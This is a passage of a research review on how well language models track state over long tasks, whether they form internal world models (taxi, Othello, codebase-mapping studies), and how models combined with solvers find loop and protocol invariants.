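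The main task is a puzzle in which a model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. Four more synthetic tasks involve simulating a simple machine, doing arithmetic, evaluating logic circuits and tracking variables in Python code. Another three use problems from existing benchmarks on software bugs, website navigation and database queries. On swapping puzzles that needed more than 20 moves, the twelve models solved 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% with a solver, a program that searches for the shortest solution. For GPT-4o, the gap between solving alone and solving with the program grew as the puzzles needed more moves.

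| Moves needed | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

This is good evidence for using a solver when one exists. It is weaker evidence about state tracking, because the solver works out the whole solution and the model only calls it and reports the answer. Without the solver, the model has to both find the moves and keep track of the items. Longer puzzles also tend to have more items, so the effects of length and size are hard to separate, although other tasks of fixed size gave similar horizons.

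Guo and colleagues offer further evidence that the limit comes from the architecture. Encouraging models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and telling them how many moves the best solution needed raised it by 4 to 7 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions added only 0.9 points on the longer puzzles. But they trained only one small model on a modest amount of data, and they acknowledge that larger trials are needed to tell whether the limit comes from the architecture or from a shortage of data.

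The test conditions matter even more for reasoning models. Guo and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort and describe the reasoning models' measured horizons as lower bounds, so the results cannot show that there is a ceiling. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are not directly comparable, because addition involves no search, but they make it hard to believe that exact tracking in general breaks down after about 30 steps.

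One of their measurements does agree with the work on self-conditioning. Models erred on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed an error. Hard puzzles could cause errors to cluster this way without self-conditioning, so the experiment with planted errors is stronger evidence.

### Stability limits and their assumptions

Two other papers from 2026 try to derive a maximum length for reasoning from the way models generate text. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, starts from a model's "decision advantage", the probability of the correct conclusion minus the probability of its negation, given the model's current internal state. Liao assumes that each step multiplies the difference between correct and incorrect lines of reasoning by at most η, a fixed number less than 1. After L steps, the advantage is then at most ρ₀ ·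 η^L, where ρ₀ is its initial value. If η is 0.99 and ρ₀ is 1, the advantage falls below 0.1 after about 229 steps.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, assume instead that small errors grow. Each step multiplies the existing error by a factor e^λ greater than 1 and adds some new noise with variance σ². Reasoning fails when the total error exceeds a tolerance Ψ, which happens after about

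N = (1/2λ) · ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²) steps.

This formula predicts much smaller gains from reducing errors than the one for independent errors. If λ is 0.1, cutting the noise to a tenth adds at most 12 steps to the horizon, whereas cutting an independent error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. It therefore matters a lot whether errors actually amplify one another.

The two papers make nearly opposite assumptions, although about different quantities. In Liao's model the differences between lines of reasoning fade, while in Li and colleagues' model they grow. Liao calls the shrinking factor an idealisation and does not derive it from how a transformer works. Both limits apply only if nothing corrects the reasoning along the way. Liao rules out backtracking, resets and outside signals that could remove the accumulated uncertainty, and Li and colleagues say their limit holds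 without external correction.

Reasoning models and agents do not fit these conditions well. A reasoning model can recompute a total, find a mistake and go back within one chain of thought. An agent gets outside feedback whenever it runs a test. The Qwen3 reasoning models also kept their accuracy after a long series of wrong answers, which should not happen if every error compounds. However, their software had removed the earlier chains of thought, which is a kind of reset.

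The experiments in the two papers do not settle whether reasoning models have such a limit. Liao used simulations and a text-based navigation game played by Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o. Agents explored more of the game and went back and forth less when their harness periodically reset their progress and removed repeated moves. This shows that resets help agents that go round in circles, but it does not measure η.

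Li and colleagues tested seven models, up to OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini, on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose and then fell as they made the models search more deeply or combine more attempts. They also built Halo, a system that monitors how widely attention spreads. When estimated uncertainty gets too high, Halo has the model summarise its reasoning and restarts from the summary. Halo scored 76.4% on RULER, a benchmark of long inputs, about three times the score of one earlier method.

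Even when models can correct their mistakes, the number of steps they can complete reliably is limited. Rechecking often failed in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, and the newest models tested on StateBench still did no better than chance on the longest sequences of difficult updates. The evidence better supports a limit that depends on the model and the task, and that training can change, than one fixed by step-by-step generation itself.

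### The dispute over puzzles

An earlier argument about the same question began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models of the time on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to zero, and near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and one other puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that generalise.

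Critics replied that the puzzles tested how much a model could write out without a mistake. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which similar models wrote a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The programs were nearly always correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up on two of the puzzles, notes that the failures were worst when models had to produce the full solution in one pass. Sinha and colleagues likewise argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before they failed.

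That explains why supplying the method made no difference, but a simple build-up of errors does not account for some of the original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet failed before move 50 with 12 disks. In a river-crossing puzzle, it made a mistake after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large versions of that puzzle are rare in training data.

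In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, on two of the puzzles. They gave the models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a separate call that showed only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were rare at every step. Another team had already used this method, with a vote at each step, to complete a million-step version of the puzzle.

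Errors were much less evenly spread across moves in Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue pieces have to change places along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models got most moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. When they made a mistake, they had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position incorrectly. For example, o4-mini tended to leave one piece out of a long row of identical red pieces. Voting could not fix this, because most votes contained the same mistake. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

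Average accuracy can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model gets each of 194 steps in a task right 99.9% of the time and one remaining step right 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, so the horizon formula predicts a 37% chance of finishing the task. The true chance is 16%, and improving the easy steps can never raise it above 20%.

Models did better on hard moves when they started a few moves earlier. On the hardest move of one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position, but always right when it had started two or three moves before. Correct moves seem to make later ones more likely to be right, just as errors can lead to more errors. Pushkin and Abbé used this finding in a harness that has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, then combines predictions from neighbouring starting points. With it, o4-mini solved 76%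 of puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. Wang and colleagues also found that looking ahead let agents recover from early mistakes that otherwise usually led to failure.

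## Whether models hold a picture of the whole system

A model that loses a running total may never have represented it accurately, or may have done so and failed to use it. Its answers alone rarely show which, so researchers have looked for the representation itself in two ways. Some examine trained networks by analyzing carefully chosen outputs or reading the networks' internal numbers. Others ask an agent to write down what it believes about a system while exploring it.

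### Two tests for a world model

A world model is an internal representation of a system's state and the rules by which that state changes. A common test for one was to check whether a model's next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can score highly on this test without tracking the system's state. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full.

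The web shop has the same problem. A shop with 70 units in stock and a shop with 75 can accept the same small orders for weeks, and the difference only matters once new orders total more than 70 units. A test can tell two states apart only if it runs long enough for them to produce different results.

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. For example, the shop is in the same state after 30 units are ordered as after 40 are ordered and 10 of those are cancelled and restocked. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts different continuations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

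Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state and invalid from the second, and let L(s) be the continuations that the model accepts after sequence s. The model's recall on the distinction test is then

|B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|,

the share of the real differences that the model respects. In the compression test there are no real differences, so a pair scores 1 if the model treats the two sequences alike and 0 if it does not.

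### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained from scratch on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one on random walks.

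| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides | Valid rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

In the last column, the researchers replaced three quarters of the network's turns with random legal ones. Replacing just 1% of turns this way cut the first network's success rate from 99% to 69%. Without these detours, that network found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

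They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Some streets pointed in impossible directions, and some would have had to pass above others. As a control, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate and drew the map those routes implied. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network was not simply making occasional mistakes with a good map.

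Language models of the time showed a similar gap on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 on compression.

### A good map, badly read

Later work has revised the best-known of these results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) noticed that the networks were still improving when the original training stopped, after one pass through the random walks. After six passes, a plain transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides with detours. Training the network to also predict its own next internal state raised these scores to 0.71 and 95%. This requires an extra component only during training, so the finished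 network is still a plain transformer.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They mainly used probes, which are simple methods for reading a property off a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each position in the text. With these they could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. A second set of probes correctly predicted which intersection a turn leads to for 89% of the legal turns tested.

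A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when they inserted a random intersection instead.

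So the network had a map and used it, but it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. When the signal for the current position weakened, the pattern for another intersection could take over, and the network picked a turn that was legal there but illegal where the taxi was. This happened mostly on rides that had lasted at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 moves from their destination. Such states made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test. The 2024 control had spread its errors evenly, which may be why it produced a much better map.

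Strengthening the correct position signal throughout a ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection. The failures came from the long rides that the test then assembled, so the test measured something other than what its name suggests.

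The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current location from the first of them at only 13% of intersections, and their street probes mostly failed. Judging by the probes, these networks never learned a proper map. Networks seem to learn less about a city from efficient routes than from aimless ones.

### Enough of the board to make a legal move

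Some of the earliest evidence that models represent a whole system came from board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which one move can flip pieces across the whole board, and found a representation of the board inside it. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, list this result with similar ones for chess and for small programs that move a robot around a grid. Each network was trained only on sequences, so it must have inferred the state from them.

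Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained such a network further on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the state of the game, to test whether it would base its answers on the board. It often gave different answers for identical boards and the same answer for different ones. When they trained a network to output the board itself, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

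In the same work, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated planetary systems predicted orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got five different formulas from five samples of planetary systems, none resembling Newton's law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as the difference between predicting what happens next and capturing the mechanism that causes it.

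Othello fits the definition of opportunistic reasoning well, because a model needs only part of the board for the next move and may not learn the rest. Beckmann and colleagues view the same tendency more favorably. Their taxi network could tell intersections apart, but it used similar patterns for those with the same legal turns, so confusing them often did no harm.

They also found that the network tracks its state by reading and updating the positions it stored over the last several moves, rather than recomputing its position from the full list of turns. Erasing those stored positions hurt its performance, but erasing the turns did not. A separate signal encodes the compass direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

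### State and foresight in larger models

The taxi and Othello networks each learned one small world. Silva and colleagues looked for comparable information in coding agents working on real software. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks, recorded their activations, and tested the program after every edit. They then trained probes to predict the test results from the activations.

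They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes reached 0.83 for whether the program passed all its tests. For whether a test that passed at the start now failed (a regression), they reached 0.75 with Laguna on the harder of two benchmarks. The agents' activations therefore carry some information about damage elsewhere in the program, but far from enough to replace running the tests.

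The probes could also predict the results of edits that the agent had not yet made. On the harder benchmark, the AUC for full correctness fell from about 0.82 for the current program to 0.65 for the program 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues call this a programming horizon. Some of this predictive ability may come from task difficulty, because a probe that detects how hard a task is can predict failure even if the agent has no plan. The AUC was still about 0.60 at 50 steps, which fits that explanation.

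Interrupting a model gives better evidence that it chooses ahead. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They cut off its chain of thought at many points and forced it to choose a direction immediately. The preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly stated its choice, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Silva and colleagues cite related work, including Lindsey and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which found information in a model's activations about words it had yet to write.

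None of this fits the strict view that a model considers only the next token. But choosing a direction on a grid takes little planning, and a model that looks ahead to its next action may still overlook how that action affects the rest of the system.

### Asking agents to draw the map

Outsiders can question most commercial models but not read their activations. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tests whether agents can work out the architecture of an unfamiliar program. Software generates Python codebases of 27 to 30 modules with uninformative file names and plants 15 or 16 constraints in each. A constraint might forbid one module to import another directly, as the shop's database rule does, or require data to be validated before it reaches a certain module. Each constraint leaves some evidence in the tests, code structure or documentation.

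The agent can take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three actions, the harness prompts it to write out its current beliefs as a structured map of modules, dependencies and constraints. Answering does not count as an action. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of reported items that are right) with recall R (the share of real items reported): F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If a codebase has 15 constraints and an agent reports 12, of which 10 are correct, the agent scores about 0.74.

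| Model | Constraints (F1) | Dependencies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The best agents found most of the planted constraints after opening about half the files. A simple program that opened configuration files first and then followed imports scored 0.58 on dependencies but found no constraints.

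Every model scored zero on constraints under an earlier version of the prompt, which did not explain what belonged in each field of the answer. When Sapunov added definitions and a worked example for each type of constraint, the scores of the three best models rose to between 0.52 and 0.78, so the earlier zeros were due to the prompt's wording. The new scores need careful interpretation too, because the examples give an agent a list of the kinds of rule to look for, which a developer joining a real project would not have. They also depend on lenient matching of the answers. Under strict matching, all models still score close to zero.

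Some agents dropped dependencies they had already found from later reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had mapped the dependencies reasonably well by its ninth action, but then dropped 12 correct ones from a single report. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than 2.5 Pro, never dropped a correct dependency. Sapunov suspects that the models that dropped dependencies write each report from scratch instead of updating the last one. If so, the information may still be available to the model and only missing from the report.

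### All the files at once, or a map to keep

Sapunov ran further tests on GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both found constraints best when they received every file at once. Gemini scored 0.70 this way, compared with 0.52 when it explored the codebase itself. GPT scored 0.76 compared with 0.74, a difference smaller than the variation between codebases. Both models scored lowest, 0.68 for GPT and 0.35 for Gemini, when they saw only the 20 most connected files, one at a time. A rule that spans several modules is apparently easier to spot when the modules are shown together.

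Dependencies did not follow this pattern. GPT mapped them much worse with all the files in view (0.46) than when it explored for itself (0.68). Sapunov attributes this to the model being overloaded by so many files at once. A larger context window may therefore help an agent with one kind of global fact and hurt it with another.

In the other test, the harness either left the agent's maps in context, deleted each one after the agent wrote it, or prompted the agent for a map only at the end.

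| Constraints (F1) | Maps kept | Maps deleted | One map at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Both models did better with their maps in context than when they wrote only one map at the end, but probably for different reasons. GPT needed to be able to reread its maps, since writing maps that were then deleted was worse than not writing them. Gemini gained almost as much when its maps were deleted, which suggests that writing them steered its exploration. But Gemini's scores with deleted maps differed by more than 0.4 between codebases, so its result could also be noise.

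Sapunov calls all these results preliminary. They cover a single architecture (a pipeline of processing stages) and three codebases, with one run per model on each codebase. The benchmark's design includes tasks in which the agent has to revise its map after the code changes or use the map for engineering work, but Sapunov has not yet reported results for them. The reported scores therefore measure how well agents find and state constraints, and an agent that lists the stock rule perfectly might still write a cancel function that breaks it.

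### From knowing to using

Several experiments measure that last step directly. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged common words on a hidden grid and showed models a long random walk across it. The models' activations came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Open-weight models mostly failed, reaching only about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could apply the rule once the structure was written out. Without the coordinates, leading reasoning models did somewhat better than the open-weight models, but still not reliably.

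*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) found the same gap between reporting a state correctly and using it. It tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, a model that handles images as well as text, on reporting a spatial state and, separately, on working out how that state would change. When the report was correct, the 4-billion-parameter model still failed the second task 62% of the time, the 9-billion model 50%, and the 27-billion model 11%. Adding the correct starting state to the prompt fixed every failure of the two larger models and 35 of the smallest model's 64. The gap shrank quickly with model size, which makes it look less like a permanent feature of language models.

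Okcu and colleagues tried to put a number on the gap. From the model's activations they estimated a belief q, a probability for each state s that the agent might be in, and from its past choices they inferred how much it values the square that each action leads to, V(s, a). The belief-action gap of the chosen action a is

R = max over a′ of E_q[V(s, a′)] − E_q[V(s, a)],

the value lost by not taking the best action under that belief. R fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the probes could locate the agent less precisely after reasoning. Chain of thought seemed to help by connecting information to action. The measure is shaky, however, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's choices among four directions before reasoning and 45% after it. Part of the fall in R may just reflect the better fit.

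Their interventions are more convincing. When they transplanted the beginning of a chain of thought from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations had much less effect, although probes could easily read information from them. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, had correctly answered that the way was blocked.

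If models often fail to use what they know when they act, making them state it first should help. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to write a short summary of the program's state before each action and forecast whether the next check would pass. Running the check showed whether the forecast was right, and the training rewarded agents for trusting correct forecasts and penalised them for trusting wrong ones. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69%, and Qwen3-32B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, rose from 25% to 57%. A matched agent trained without the forecasts reached 51%, so most of the gain in success rate came from reinforcement learning in general, and stating and checking the forecasts added the remaining six points.

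## Whether models can find invariants that a solver accepts

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design has a stated property. A solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true, either proves the invariant a model proposes or does not. This is the strictest test of whether a model can find and state an invariant, because the score doesn't depend on lenient matching or on which tests someone wrote. The tasks range from loops of a few lines to protocols that coordinate many computers.

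### Inductive invariants

A verifier needs an inductive invariant to prove a property of a loop that may run any number of times. The invariant must meet the initiation and consecution conditions described earlier and be strong enough to imply the property when the loop ends.

1. Initiation: P ⇒ I.
2. Consecution, or preservation: if I and B hold before S runs, I holds afterwards.
3. Strength: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q.

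The third condition excludes statements that are true but useless for the proof.

Suppose x and y both start at 0, and a loop repeats "add y to x, then add 1 to y". The values of x are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on, which means x ≥ 0 is always true. But x ≥ 0 is not inductive by itself, because the second condition has to hold for every state that satisfies I, including states the program never reaches. The state x = 0, y = −1 satisfies x ≥ 0, but the next pass sets x to −1. Adding y ≥ 0 makes the invariant inductive, because if x and y are both at least 0 before a pass, then so are x + y and y + 1.

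The proof therefore needs a stronger claim than the one being proved, and the extra part concerns a different variable. Finding that part requires noticing what x depends on over the whole run. Finding such invariants is undecidable in general, as *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes, so no program can find one in every case.

### Short programs

Most researchers combine a model with a solver in a loop called generate-and-check. The model reads the program and the property and proposes an invariant. Other software then negates each of the three conditions, and the solver searches for values that make the negation true. If there are none, the invariant is proved. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, such as x = 0 and y = −1, which goes into the model's next prompt. The loop never accepts a bad guess, though each one adds time.

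Models from 2024 were weak at finding invariants that a solver accepts. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Mistral-large on 210 problems, with 50 attempts at each. GPT-4o solved 40% with a plain prompt and 49% with instructions for deriving an invariant. The best result was 78%, when the prompt also included solved examples. The models were much worse at repair, fixing at most 16% of failed invariants even with the solver's feedback.

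Akhond and colleagues also asked for statements that met one condition at a time. GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of problems for the first condition and 40% for the third, but only 15% for the second, preservation. The figures are hard to interpret because a statement that is always true, such as 0 = 0, meets the first two conditions. GPT-4o evidently attempted useful statements instead, and these tended to fail preservation.

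Reasoning models did far better on short programs. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) paired three of OpenAI's early reasoning models with the solver Z3 on Code2Inv, a benchmark of 133 C programs with one loop each. All three pairs solved every problem, while the previous best system had solved 107 and ESBMC, a conventional verifier with no language model, solved 68. The largest model, o1, was right on its first proposal every time, so Z3 only confirmed its answers. Code2Inv dates from 2018, so the models may have seen similar problems in training, but this is still good evidence that a model can find a fact that holds on every pass of a small loop.

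Results on longer programs are less favorable. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects 866 problems from a verification competition. The programs average 52 lines, about two to three times as long as those in earlier collections, and many have several loops, functions or arrays. Each model proposes one invariant per program, without feedback. A solver, UAutomizer, then checks in parallel whether the invariant is true and whether the target property follows if the invariant is assumed. UAutomizer can also look for invariants by itself, so the experiment shows what the model adds.

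Nine models each produced between 342 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 710 (GPT-5.2) invariants that the solver verified. But GPT-5.2's invariants led to only 21 proofs that UAutomizer could not complete alone with a limit of 60 seconds per program, and only 1 with a limit of 500 seconds. Taking the best of eight proposals raised these numbers to 25 and 3.

Wei and colleagues read 50 of the proposals on which the solver ran out of time. Only 7 were false. Another 19 repeated the property to be proved, which in the small loop above would mean offering x ≥ 0 as the reason why x ≥ 0. Four more nearly repeated it, and 9 were trivial bounds. Most of the 50 proposals were therefore reasonable statements about the program that did not help prove anything.

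However, on a separate set of hard programs that UAutomizer could not verify in ten minutes, GPT-5.2's invariants led to 24 proofs, all within 250 seconds. Models seem to help most when a short insight can replace a long search, and the main benchmark contains few such programs that the solver cannot eventually verify alone.

*Learning from Mutants* notes that the first experiments with GPT-4 can no longer be repeated because OpenAI withdrew the model from its API in 2026. This is one reason for the paper's approach, which is to train small models on deliberately broken invariants and then have them repair their proposals using a verifier's feedback.

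### Pointing out the faulty step

A counterexample shows that an invariant fails, but not where the reasoning behind it went wrong. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool designed to find those reasoning errors.

In the paper's main example, a number a starts at 0. A loop counts j from 1 up to m, and each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. But it left out an upper limit on j, so the invariant allowed j to be arbitrarily large when the loop ended.

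When told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its bound on a with a worse one, −m ≤ a ≤ m, which was the property to be proved. A single pass through the loop isn't guaranteed to preserve that bound, because a could already equal m and then grow by 1. LORIS instead works through five steps.

1. Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, checks the three conditions, and LORIS picks one that failed.
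2. The model writes a step-by-step proof in ordinary language that this condition holds.
3. A separate session of the model translates each step into logical implications.
4. Z3 checks each implication by itself.
5. LORIS tells the model which implication is false and asks for a better invariant.

Here the false step was "j is greater than m, so j equals m + 1". With this information, the model added j ≤ m + 1 and the proof succeeded.

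Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs, all with a single loop and only numerical properties. The table shows how many programs each model solved in at least one run.

| Model | Solved on a first attempt | Solved only after feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 305 | 140 | 445 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 322 | 121 | 443 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 258 | 181 | 439 |
| o4-mini | 324 | 111 | 435 |

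The better of two earlier tools that send back counterexamples solved 414 programs with GPT-4.1, under the same limits on time and text. About 73% of LORIS's rounds of feedback brought the invariant closer to a known correct one. The researchers checked 108 steps of the translation into logic by hand and found 18 wrong. Such errors can slow the search but cannot lead to a false proof, because Frama-C still has to accept the final invariant.

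These results partly support the view that models have enough information but lack a dependable check. The models often had most of the invariant and could supply the rest without any new facts about the program. But in the main example, the model had to be told which step was false, not just that something was wrong.

Li and colleagues also examined the programs that LORIS could not solve. A few failures came from limitations of Frama-C or from faulty benchmark programs. Most of the others were of two kinds. Li and colleagues give a case study of each but don't say how common either was.

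In one case, the model misunderstood the program as a whole. The loop changes four variables, and one of its branches replaces y with −y, but only if y > 10w and z ≥ 100x. Throughout the program, z = 10w and y ≤ 100x. Running the branch would therefore require y > z ≥ 100x ≥ y, which is impossible, so the branch is dead code and y never becomes negative.

GPT-4.1 assumed that y could be negative and built its invariants on that assumption. After feedback, it tried to handle negative values better instead of checking whether they could occur. Verifying one step at a time works poorly here because every step relies on the same mistaken assumption. The model would have had to combine facts from different parts of the loop to determine that one part never runs.

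In the other case, the model weakened an invariant that it should have strengthened. The program has a setting called flag. If flag is on, k stays at 0, and if it is off, j always equals 2k + 2. The model merged the two cases into "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0". That statement is true but not inductive, because it does not specify which case applies. Including flag in the invariant fixes this.

After being told that preservation had failed, the model weakened the invariant to the claim that j − 2k − 2 is divisible by 4, or deleted it. The weaker claim passes the preservation check but cannot prove the final property. Weakening or deleting a claim is the right response if the claim is false, but if it is true and just not inductive, the proof needs an additional claim, as x ≥ 0 needed y ≥ 0.

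### Protocols that coordinate many computers

A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which computers, called nodes, exchange messages to reach a common decision. Its invariants are usually global because they relate the states of different nodes. In the two-phase commit protocol, for example, a coordinator asks every node to vote on a change. It tells them to commit the change if all vote yes, and to abort if any votes no or crashes.

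*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this protocol with three safety requirements. No node may commit if another has aborted, a commit requires a yes vote from every node, and an abort requires a warning flag to be on. These requirements are not inductive. A state in which a node has received an abort signal while the flag is off satisfies all three, but the node's next step violates at least one. The protocol never reaches that state, and the invariant must include a clause that excludes it.

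Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the whole invariant at once and returned a counterexample after each failure. The model made 44 attempts in ten minutes, and all failed. Each attempt had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct. But the model often included a clause under which an abort signal implies that some node did not vote yes, which is false because a node can vote yes and then crash. The counterexamples did not show which clause was wrong, so the model went back and forth between similar versions.

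The researchers then put the same model inside IC3, an established algorithm that builds an invariant one clause at a time.

1. A checker looks for a bad state, meaning one that the current clauses allow but from which a single step breaks the safety requirements.
2. It traces that state backwards. If the trail leads to a starting state, the protocol has a real fault.
3. If the trail ends earlier, the language model proposes clauses that would exclude the state where it ends. The checkers discard any clause that is false in a state the protocol can reach, or that does not follow from the clauses already in place.
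4. The algorithm keeps one set of clauses for each number of steps from the start, and carries each clause forward as far as it remains valid. When two neighbouring sets are the same, they form an inductive invariant.

This method took 171 seconds and two requests to the model on two-phase commit. One clause the model contributed was that the abort signal has gone either to every node or to none. Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 29 protocols, allowing ten minutes for most and two hours for the two hardest.

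| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, with counterexamples | 23 |
| IC3PO, a version of IC3 without a language model | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash inside IC3 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 inside IC3 | 29 |

The first row shows that a model can often write a complete invariant for a simple protocol, which counts against the strict view that models only reason locally. Claude alone failed on the same three protocols as IC3PO, but IC3 and Claude together succeeded on them. IC3 divided the problem into small questions and rejected bad answers, while the model supplied general rules that IC3PO's more restricted method did not find.

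This division of labour fits opportunistic reasoning. Claude left out or misstated global facts when it had to list them all, but it could state one when a specific bad state made it relevant. The comparison is limited because Claude working alone could not run the checkers on individual clauses. Cao and colleagues also tried an agent that could call the tools itself, but it was slow and tended to stop too early.

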